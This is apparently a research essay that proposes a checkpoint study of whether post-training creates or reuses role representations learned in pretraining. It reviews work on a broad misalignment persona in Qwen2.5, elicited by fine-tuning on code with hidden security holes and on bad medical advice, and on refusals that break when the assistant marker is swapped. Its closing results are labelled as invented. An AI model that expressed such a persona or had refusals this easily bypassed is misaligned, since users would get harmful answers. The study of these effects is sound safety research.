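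The advantage on these dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers matched the persona from pretraining, and not when the researchers kept the original answers from their source datasets. Using the same assistant marker in both stages made little difference. This suggests that the model connected its assistant role to the earlier persona mainly through the content and style of the answers rather than the marker.

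Another experiment shows more directly that some of the assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited the article, then used prompts that would normally lead the model to cite it. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the control never did. The model could only have learned these citations from pretraining, but it made them as an assistant answering a user.

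This is good evidence that post-training can put old knowledge to a new use. However, the researchers measured answers and probabilities, not a persona vector, so the results are consistent with either selection or late expression. There may also be some addition, because the comments in pretraining reacted to documents and never answered anyone, so the model still had to learn in fine-tuning how an assistant takes turns with a user. The values it carried over from pretraining are closer to traits than to a role.

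One fine-tuning recipe without reinforcement learning is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% did little to instill those values, but the examples mostly taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

The same models provide some evidence about shortcuts, because they had tied refusal closely to one familiar marker. When the researchers replaced the assistant marker with a different label at test time, refusals broke down in every model, while answers to the moral dilemmas barely changed. Testing for the assistant role through refusals alone would therefore give a very different result from testing through values.

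### A readable persona that steering could not bring out

The evidence that best matches late expression concerns a persona of broad misbehaviour in Qwen2.5, though this persona is a cluster of traits rather than a role. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* elicited it by fine-tuning the models on harmful examples, such as code with undisclosed security holes. The persona's direction is the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on well-behaved ones.

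This direction already separated misaligned answers from well-behaved ones in the base model. A randomly chosen misaligned answer scored higher than a randomly chosen well-behaved one about 89% of the time. Shuffling the labels reduced this to chance, which rules out a probe that memorised its examples, but not one that responds to hostile wording. However, steering the base model along the same direction mostly damaged its coherence.

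They then added the direction to another model from the same pretraining run, one that could answer questions coherently. That model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the direction evidently had some influence on a model that could express it. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left the rate almost unchanged.

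The paper calls this a gap between representation and expression. On that reading, post-training puts an existing representation to a new use. But the direction also changes somewhat, since the cosine similarity between its base and instruction-tuned versions is about 0.80, or 0.31 after correcting for the uneven spread of activations. The paper claims only that the direction predates post-training, because Qwen's pretraining text may include material written by aligned models.

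Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, that steering the base model failed because it had not yet learned to answer questions. When they fine-tuned the base model on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 22% for the instruction-tuned model. About 7,000 medical questions with bad answers were therefore enough to produce misalignment without full instruction tuning, and they also taught the base model to answer questions.

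The unmodified base model may have failed because it could not hold a question-and-answer conversation, rather than because its misalignment direction had too little influence on the output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues successfully steered base Olmo 3 towards evil, testing it with passages to continue instead of questions to answer. Repeating the Qwen test with such passages would show how much of the gap depends on the format.

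### A more reassuring adviser

Olmo 3's way of giving advice changes greatly between training stages, although the evidence comes only from the model's answers. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) sorted replies to requests for personal advice into five "personas". The Healer and the Stoic both help the person make her own decision, the Healer by supporting her and the Stoic by challenging her. The Enabler comforts her but undermines her judgement, the Doomer criticises her without offering a way forward, and the Technician gives neutral practical help. A single adviser might take any of these approaches on different days, so they are closer to traits than to roles.

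The researchers tested four released stages of Olmo 3 7B on 1,652 situations, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge. Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after instruction tuning and 78.2% after preference optimisation, then fell to 74.0% in the final Instruct model. Most of the change happened during instruction tuning, whereas the suppression of traits in the same family happened mostly during preference optimisation.

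They also measured diversity as an effective number of personas,

*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of replies in each category. *N* is 1 if every reply takes the same approach and 5 if all five are equally common. If 74% of replies were Healer and the other 26% were all Technician, *N* would be about 1.8. The Instruct model scored 2.33 and the human replies 4.08. The decline in diversity after post-training appeared only with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, while the rise in Healer replies appeared with all three judges. The shift towards reassurance is therefore much better established than the loss of variety.

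Prompt format is another possible cause. A base model has had little exposure to chat templates, so using the same chat prompt at every stage would put it at a disadvantage, but giving it a different one would change the prompt along with the training. The difference between the base and SFT models also includes the effects of the Think stage. Kumar and colleagues caution that comparing released checkpoints does not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

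The base model's advice may have been more varied, but it was hardly better suited to the situation. Agreement with the approach of the human reply stayed between 0.066 and 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Post-training may therefore have replaced varied but poorly matched advice with a default approach. The other approaches did not disappear, though where the human reply called for a constructive challenge, at least one of six Instruct replies provided it only 7.9% of the time. Guidance based on the human reply roughly tripled that figure. This fits selection fairly well, because a suitable prompt could still bring out an approach that the default had made rare.

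#### What the model could read before it replied

Kumar and colleagues also used a linear probe to predict, from the Instruct model's activation at the end of the prompt, whether the situation called for support, challenge or practical help. The probe's accuracy was 65.4%, averaged over the three categories, while the model's own replies matched the right category 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for a challenge, the probe's accuracy was 75%, and the replies matched 5% of the time.

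The gap may not be late expression, although it looks like it. A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them, already reached 59.9%. Most of what the probe could read was therefore available from the words of the request. The probe had also learned from labelled examples which approach Reddit users tended to favour. The Instruct model was not taught this preference, so it may have treated reassurance as the better answer rather than failed to use what it represented.

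Further training gives a better test because the probe and the replies can be compared before and after it. The Instruct model was trained on its own replies, selected to match the human approach, and then with reinforcement learning to improve their quality. Reply accuracy rose from 30.8% to 44.9%, while probe accuracy hardly changed, at 62.3%. When a probe indicated that a challenge was warranted, the original model challenged the person 19% of the time and the retrained model 61%. This would be expected if training had given existing information more control over the reply. But similar probe accuracy does not prove that the representation stayed the same, and nobody ablated it to test whether the new replies depended on it.

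Training directly on the human replies had the opposite effect. Probe accuracy rose slightly, to 67.8%, but reply accuracy fell to 23.4% because many attempts at support or challenge became Enabler or Doomer replies. A representation can therefore become easier for a probe to read while the model gets worse at acting on it.

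## A study across checkpoints and sizes that would separate the accounts

A limited search found no study that follows a role through both pretraining and post-training, although public checkpoints and existing methods are nearly enough for one. The first part of the proposed study uses Pythia to find when roles become readable and how model size affects the timing. The second part follows Olmo 3 7B from early pretraining through SFT, DPO and RLVR to find out whether post-training creates the assistant role or reuses an existing one. The table shows which methods are already published and which parts are new to this proposal.

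| Step | Published method | Original to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Score given text, not generated text | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, for word forms | Passages for 60 roles in four formats |
| Give every role the same situations | Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | A comparison with the average of all roles, which works in base models |
| Use the untrained network as a baseline | van der Wal and colleagues, for grammar and topic | A ranking score for roles |
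| Compare role-similarity matrices with shuffled ones | Gröger and colleagues, for the shuffling | Similarities computed across formats |
| Carry vectors from pretraining into post-trained models | Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for traits | The share of a role vector that base directions reconstruct |
| Ablate a base direction after post-training | Du and colleagues, for refusal | A ratio that compares it with the model's own direction |
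| Decide between the accounts | None | All the cut-offs |

### Sixty roles in matched passages

Forty-eight of the roles are social, with six in each of eight fields. Law, for example, has a judge, a barrister, a witness, a juror, a court clerk and a police officer, so identifying a text as being about law isn't enough to distinguish a judge from a barrister. The other 12 roles are conversational, and include the person who asks, the person who answers, an interviewer, a moderator and an AI assistant. They also include a human help-desk worker, who does much of what the AI assistant does.

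Each role has 40 passages of about 200 tokens, one for every combination of ten situations and four formats (dialogue, letter, diary and story). All 60 roles share the situations, so the judge and the nurse each write a letter about the same dog bite. Editors delete job titles and giveaway phrases such as "this court". They then train a classifier on word counts alone, and its score on unseen formats is the baseline a network has to beat.

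Conversational roles need a stricter match, because a user and an assistant can write the same sentence. Each dialogue passage therefore ends with 30 tokens that are the same whichever role speaks them, and the researchers average activations over only those tokens. Two ordinary names label the speakers, and the researchers swap the names in half of the passages. People write half of all the passages and a language model drafts the rest, so the researchers can test whether vectors from one half identify roles in the other. Without the human-written passages, a base model's activations might only reflect distinctions that a post-trained model had put into the wording.

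Every checkpoint reads these passages and none has to write anything, which removes the need for fluency that limited how early Moskvoretskii and colleagues could detect a trait. At each layer, the vector for role *r* is

**v**(*r*) = mean over *s*, *f* of [**h**(*r*, *s*, *f*) − mean over all roles of **h**(·, *s*, *f*)]

where **h**(*r*, *s*, *f*) is the average activation on the passage for that role, situation *s* and format *f*. The subtraction cancels whatever the dog bite or the letter contributes to all 60 roles alike.

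To test the vectors, the researchers hold out one format and two situations at a time and build each role's vector from the 24 passages that share neither. Twenty rounds cover all 40 passages. For each test passage, they subtract the average for its situation and format, then calculate the fraction of the other 59 role vectors that lie further from it than its own role's vector does. For example, if a judge's letter is closer to the barrister and clerk vectors than to the judge vector, but the other 57 are further away, the score is 57/59, or 0.97. Chance is 0.5. They also compute the score using only the five other roles in the same field. The abstraction score also requires accuracy on familiar formats, which they measure with test passages in those formats. They average every score over the middle half of the layers to avoid choosing a layer that scores well by chance.

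### Dating onset in Pythia

The five sizes are 70M, 160M, 410M, 2.8B and 12B. For each, the researchers use the untrained network and 19 later checkpoints, at steps 16, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000, 24,000, 32,000, 48,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 143,000. If a role becomes readable between steps 16,000 and 24,000, they run the seven released checkpoints in between.

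The second pass matters because widely spaced checkpoints can make separate events look like one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used ten checkpoints per model. In Pythia 1B, attention heads that continue repeated sequences and heads that concentrate on the first token both appeared at the 6-billion-token checkpoint, but the paper warns that these may be two transitions.

Even Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested five Pythia models of 70M to 410M parameters on copying repeated random sequences. Their advantage on the repeated part rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats (units of log-probability) across this gap. The paper interprets the shared timing as a sign that the training configuration, such as batch size, determines when the change happens. But the models could have changed at different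 points within the gap, nearly a factor of two apart in tokens, and still seem to change together.

Binary search would take less compute than the fixed grid, since it needs only about eight of Pythia's 154 checkpoints to find an onset. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to find when simple capabilities emerged, after checking that models did not lose them again. Role representations may be less stable. The evil vector in Olmo 3 passed its test at one checkpoint and failed at the next, and a binary search could have sampled either one. The fixed grid would reveal such reversals.

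The grouping by field also allows a test of whether a network has to recognise legal text before it can tell a judge from a barrister. If it does, the score between fields should rise before the score within them. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial precedent in simple tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combined simpler ones, such as forming "running" from "run" and then capitalising it, emerged no earlier than its components.

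To compare model sizes, the researchers compute a matrix of cosine similarities between roles for each model, covering 1,770 distinct pairs. Each cosine compares one role's vector from two formats with the other role's vector from the remaining two, so that shared conventions of a format, such as letter-writing, can't make two roles look alike. The researchers then correlate the matrices between sizes and correct for chance by shuffling the role names.

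### Thresholds that create jumps

The date of an onset depends on where one sets the bar, and researchers have argued about this problem for years in connection with "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the method of scoring often creates the jump. If an answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, then

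P(whole answer correct) ≈ *p*^*L*

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Small test sets can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time will usually score zero on 50 questions.

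Role scores can mislead in the same way. Suppose two models both score 0.55 at 1 billion tokens, and each doubling of the tokens adds 0.020 to the small model's score and 0.025 to the large one's. The large model reaches a threshold of 0.65 at 16 billion tokens, and the small one reaches it at 32 billion. If the threshold is 0.75 instead, the large model reaches it at 256 billion tokens, but the small one doesn't reach it within Pythia's 300 billion. The higher threshold makes the role look like an emergent ability of large models, even though the large model's final score is 0.76, the small model's is 0.71, and neither curve jumps.

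Setting the threshold relative to each model's own best score does not solve this. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which 91 tasks emerged in models of 410M to 13B parameters. The orders correlated at 0.81 on average across 45 pairs of models when the threshold was fixed, but agreed substantially less when it was relative. They suggest that a weak model can reach a large fraction of its own low best score early on without being able to do the task.

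Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply to the mirage argument in which some abilities appeared only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scores. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue against both views. They made 80 versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B by giving the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained each on news mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of versions scored near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A continuous measure of loss also showed two groups. If training runs split like this, a graph with one run per size can jump because the run at the next size happened to land in the successful group, even if the odds of success rose gradually.

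These versions shared nearly all their starting weights and were mainly relearning how to answer in the required format, so they are weak evidence about how often full pretraining runs would split over a role. Together with the mirage argument, though, they are a good reason to publish the whole curve for every run. In the proposed study, an onset is the first checkpoint at which the score passes a fixed threshold, exceeds the scores of the untrained network and the word-count classifier, exceeds 95% of shuffled-label scores, and stays above the threshold at the next checkpoint. The researchers report onsets for thresholds of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. If the model sizes do not reach onset in the same order at all three thresholds, the researchers do not claim that size affects timing.

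In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They ask instead whether an internal mechanism explains the ability and whether intervening on that mechanism changes behaviour. By that standard, a study that dates the onset of a role representation also needs steering and ablation experiments to test whether the representation affects behaviour.

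### Few seeds where models are capable

Baherwani and colleagues tested ten seeds at each of Pythia's five smallest sizes, from 14M to 410M. Runs of the same size acquired the same capability at quite different times. In a repetition task, all ten runs at both 160M and 410M acquired the capability, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. Some of this variation may come from the threshold for success, which required the right token to be the most probable one after a single prompt. However, the researchers report similar findings with several prompts.

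Suppose role onsets vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one doubling in tokens. With ten seeds at each of two sizes, the 95% margin on the difference in average onset is about 0.9 doublings, so a twofold difference in tokens would just be detectable. With one run at each size, the margin is about 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven. Even if a 12B model represented judges after a quarter of the tokens that a 2.8B model needed, variation between seeds could explain the difference.

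The spread across seeds may also differ between large and small models. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into phases using statistics of its weights. The first phase change came at step 2,000 in every 160M run. In the 410M runs, excluding the two outliers, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. The deduplicated Pythia models provide a second run at 2.8B and 12B, though on slightly different data. Zhao and colleagues' shortcut would be a poor substitute for more seeds, because every version starts from the same pretrained middle layers, which may already represent the roles.

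The model sizes with repeated seeds are also the least able to play roles. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410M because they performed too poorly, so 410M is the only size in both sets, with eight stable runs. This is less of a problem if the models only have to read text, because a model may distinguish a judge's letter from a barrister's long before it can write either. A failure at 70M would still be ambiguous, since the model might be too small to make any distinction that fine. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, so the study should record when a role can no longer be detected as well as when it first appears.

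### From early pretraining to RLVR in Olmo 3

Part two uses 20 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Fourteen come from pretraining, the last of them just before midtraining, and two come from the ends of midtraining and long-context training. The other four are the SFT, DPO and final RLVR models of the Think line and one RL-Zero model. The Think line is the better choice because, unlike the Instruct line, it starts directly from the base model. All 20 checkpoints receive the same passages as the Pythia models, in plain text without chat markers.

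The researchers then intervene on ten roles (the assistant, the user and eight everyday ones) at eight checkpoints: three from early pretraining, the last before midtraining, the finished base model, and the SFT, DPO and RLVR models. Some checkpoints can't write well, so the researchers score passages by *role advantage*, which is the average log-probability per token of passages in one role minus that of passages in five other roles about the same situation in the same format. Adding a judge vector, for example, should raise the judge's advantage. They add each vector at its natural length at layer 16, where Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered most traits.

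A post-trained model is normally in the assistant role already, so pushing it further towards the assistant might change little. Every scored passage therefore follows the same 50-token lead-in, in which a farmer is speaking. For ablation, the lead-in also names the next speaker's role. The researchers record how much naming the role raises the role advantage, then remove a direction at every layer and measure how much of the rise disappears. They test each model's own direction, the direction from the last checkpoint before midtraining, and a random direction.

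The researchers repeat the interventions on generated text for checkpoints where at least half of the unsteered continuations score above 50 for coherence. Post-trained models also answer new requests in their chat format. Generated text is a more natural test of behaviour than the log-probabilities, but the results depend on a judge model and on how coherent the text is, so the researchers use the log-probabilities to compare stages.

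### What it would cost

Sixty roles with 40 passages of 200 tokens come to 480,000 tokens per checkpoint, or 48 million for five sizes at 20 checkpoints each. Reading one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. The five models have 15.44 billion parameters between them, and each reads 9.6 million tokens, so the total is

2 × 15.44 billion × 9.6 million ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations

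The times below assume one graphics processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second.

| Work | Tokens | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes, one run each | 48M | 3.0 × 10^17 | 49 minutes |
| Nine more seeds at 70M, 160M and 410M | 259M | 1.1 × 10^17 | 18 minutes |
| Olmo 3 7B, 20 checkpoints | 9.6M | 1.3 × 10^17 | 22 minutes |
| Steering and ablation on given text | 38M | 5.4 × 10^17 | 90 minutes |

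The extra seeds use more than five times as many tokens as the five main runs but only slightly more than a third of the computation, because the models are small. The fourth row covers ten roles, eight conditions and eight checkpoints, with 240 passages of 250 tokens each time. The work in all four rows takes about three hours, or one twenty-thousandth of the computation used to train Pythia 12B. At two bytes per parameter, the checkpoints occupy about 1.1 terabytes, and downloading them at 100 megabytes per second would take as long as running them.

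Preparing the text takes the most work. The 2,400 passages total about 360,000 words, and an editor reading at 250 words a minute would need 24 hours to read them once, before changing anything. Scoring generated text would add perhaps 200,000 calls to a judge model.

### Decision rules

The researchers should fix the rules before they run Olmo 3, and can use OLMo 2 as a pilot. Three quantities matter.

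The first is the share of a post-trained role vector that base directions reconstruct. For each role, the researchers take its own vector from the last checkpoint before midtraining and the vectors of 20 other roles, such as teacher, librarian and help-desk worker, which they list in advance. If *P* projects onto the space that these 21 directions span,

share = ‖*P***v**‖² / ‖**v**‖²

For example, if the post-trained vector is (2, 1, 2) and the base directions span the first two coordinates, the projection is (2, 1, 0) and the share is 5/9, or 0.56. The list has to be short because the vectors of all 60 roles sum to zero, so the other 59 would always reproduce the base assistant vector exactly, even if it contained something that no shorter list could supply. The base and post-trained vectors also must come from different situations, because quirks of a shared passage would otherwise appear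 in both.

Post-training moves every direction somewhat, so the assistant's share is hard to interpret without a comparison. The *relative share* is the assistant's share minus the share for vectors with shuffled role labels, divided by the same difference for the everyday roles. A value of 1 means that as much of the assistant vector comes from the base model as for everyday roles such as the judge or the nurse.

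The *ablation ratio* is the damage to the role from removing the base direction, divided by the damage from removing the post-trained model's own direction. Both values are net of the damage from removing a random direction. The ratio is meaningful only if removing the model's own direction clearly damages the role. Without the correction for random directions, Du and colleagues' refusal results for Llama 3.1 Instruct would give a ratio of about 0.03.

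Finally, the *steering ratio* is the effect of steering in the base model divided by the effect after SFT, using each model's own vector. Late expression predicts that the steering effect jumps at SFT while the ranking score stays flat, but the jump supports this account only if it is specific to the assistant. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that in Pythia 2.8B, the geometry of internal representations changed about 49,000 steps before the model began to solve a hard logical ordering task. Seven easier benchmarks showed no such lead. Some delay between representing something and using it may therefore be normal for anything difficult, even without post-training.

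| Measure for the assistant | Selection | Late expression | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score before midtraining | At least 0.75 | At least 0.75, and within 0.05 of the score after SFT | No better than word counts |
| Relative share | At least 0.6 | At least 0.6 | At most 0.3 |
| Ablation ratio | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 | At most 0.2 |
| Steering ratio | At least 0.7 | At most 0.4, with everyday roles at 0.7 or more | Not used |

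The cut-offs are judgement calls, and the gaps between them are deliberate. An account is supported only if the 95% interval for every measure in its column lies entirely on the right side of the cut-off. A high relative share with a low ablation ratio would mean that the old direction is still present but the model no longer depends on it, and none of the three accounts would be supported.

### One invented set of results

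Suppose the study produced the following figures. Damage and steering effects are changes in role advantage, in nats per token.

| Measurement | Assistant | Average of eight everyday roles |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score from word counts | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Ranking score before midtraining, then after SFT | 0.81, then 0.84 | 0.90, then 0.91 |
| Share reconstructed after SFT (0.06 with shuffled labels) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
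| Damage after SFT from removing the model's own, the base and a random direction | 0.18, 0.13 and 0.01 | Not used |
| Steering effect before midtraining, then after SFT | 0.03, then 0.14 | 0.10, then 0.12 |

The base model's score for the assistant role is well above what word counts allow, and SFT raises it by only 0.03. The relative share is (0.42 − 0.06)/(0.60 − 0.06), or 0.67. The ablation ratio is (0.13 − 0.01)/(0.18 − 0.01), or 0.71. If the intervals are narrow enough, these figures rule out addition as the main account, because the post-trained model still relies heavily on a direction that existed before training on Ai2's instruction data. Some new structure is still possible, since the assistant role keeps only two thirds of the overlap that an everyday role keeps.

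That leaves selection and late expression. The assistant's steering ratio is 0.03/0.14, or 0.21, and the everyday roles' is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. SFT has made the assistant direction nearly five times as effective without making it much easier to read, and has hardly changed the others, so the result counts as late expression.

Small changes to the figures would change the conclusion. If steering towards everyday roles had also risen from 0.03 to 0.12, SFT would have made the model easier to steer in general, and the result could not distinguish selection from late expression. If the assistant's steering effect had been 0.11 before midtraining, its ratio would be 0.79 and the result would support selection. If the assistant's share had been 0.12 and removing the base direction had done damage of only 0.02, both measures would support addition. The ranking score of 0.81 would still prevent a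 conclusion, because an assistant role should not be readable from a base model that has none.

If the results favoured late expression, a follow-up could use a method from Baherwani and colleagues, who took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a capability appeared, imposed them on the checkpoint just before, and recovered most of the missing performance. The follow-up would impose attention patterns from the SFT model on the base model while steering it towards the assistant. If the old vector then worked, post-training would have changed which positions the later layers read the role from, rather than how the role is represented.

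### Limits that more checkpoints would not remove

Passages about the same situation, such as the dog bite, are not independent evidence, so ten situations are few for a 95% interval. Doubling the situations would double the reading time to about three hours and the editing time to at least 48 hours, but would be a better use of money than adding a sixth model size. Role vectors may also miss roles that no single direction captures. A small nonlinear classifier on the same activations would detect some of these, but it would not supply a vector for steering.

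The most serious limit is that Olmo 3 is a single lineage, and a readable assistant before midtraining could come from chatbot conversations in its web text. Pythia's ranking score for the assistant is a partial check, because the Pile is older than ChatGPT, but the Pythia suite has no post-trained models on which to test reuse. Researchers could make some by instruction-tuning Pythia 2.8B. One pass over 1.1 billion tokens, about the amount of Tulu 3 SFT data in Olmo 3's midtraining, would take roughly 1.8 × 10^19 operations, or 51 hours on the same processor. Three runs with different data orders would take a little over six days and would give the first estimate of how much the verdict varies between post-training runs.
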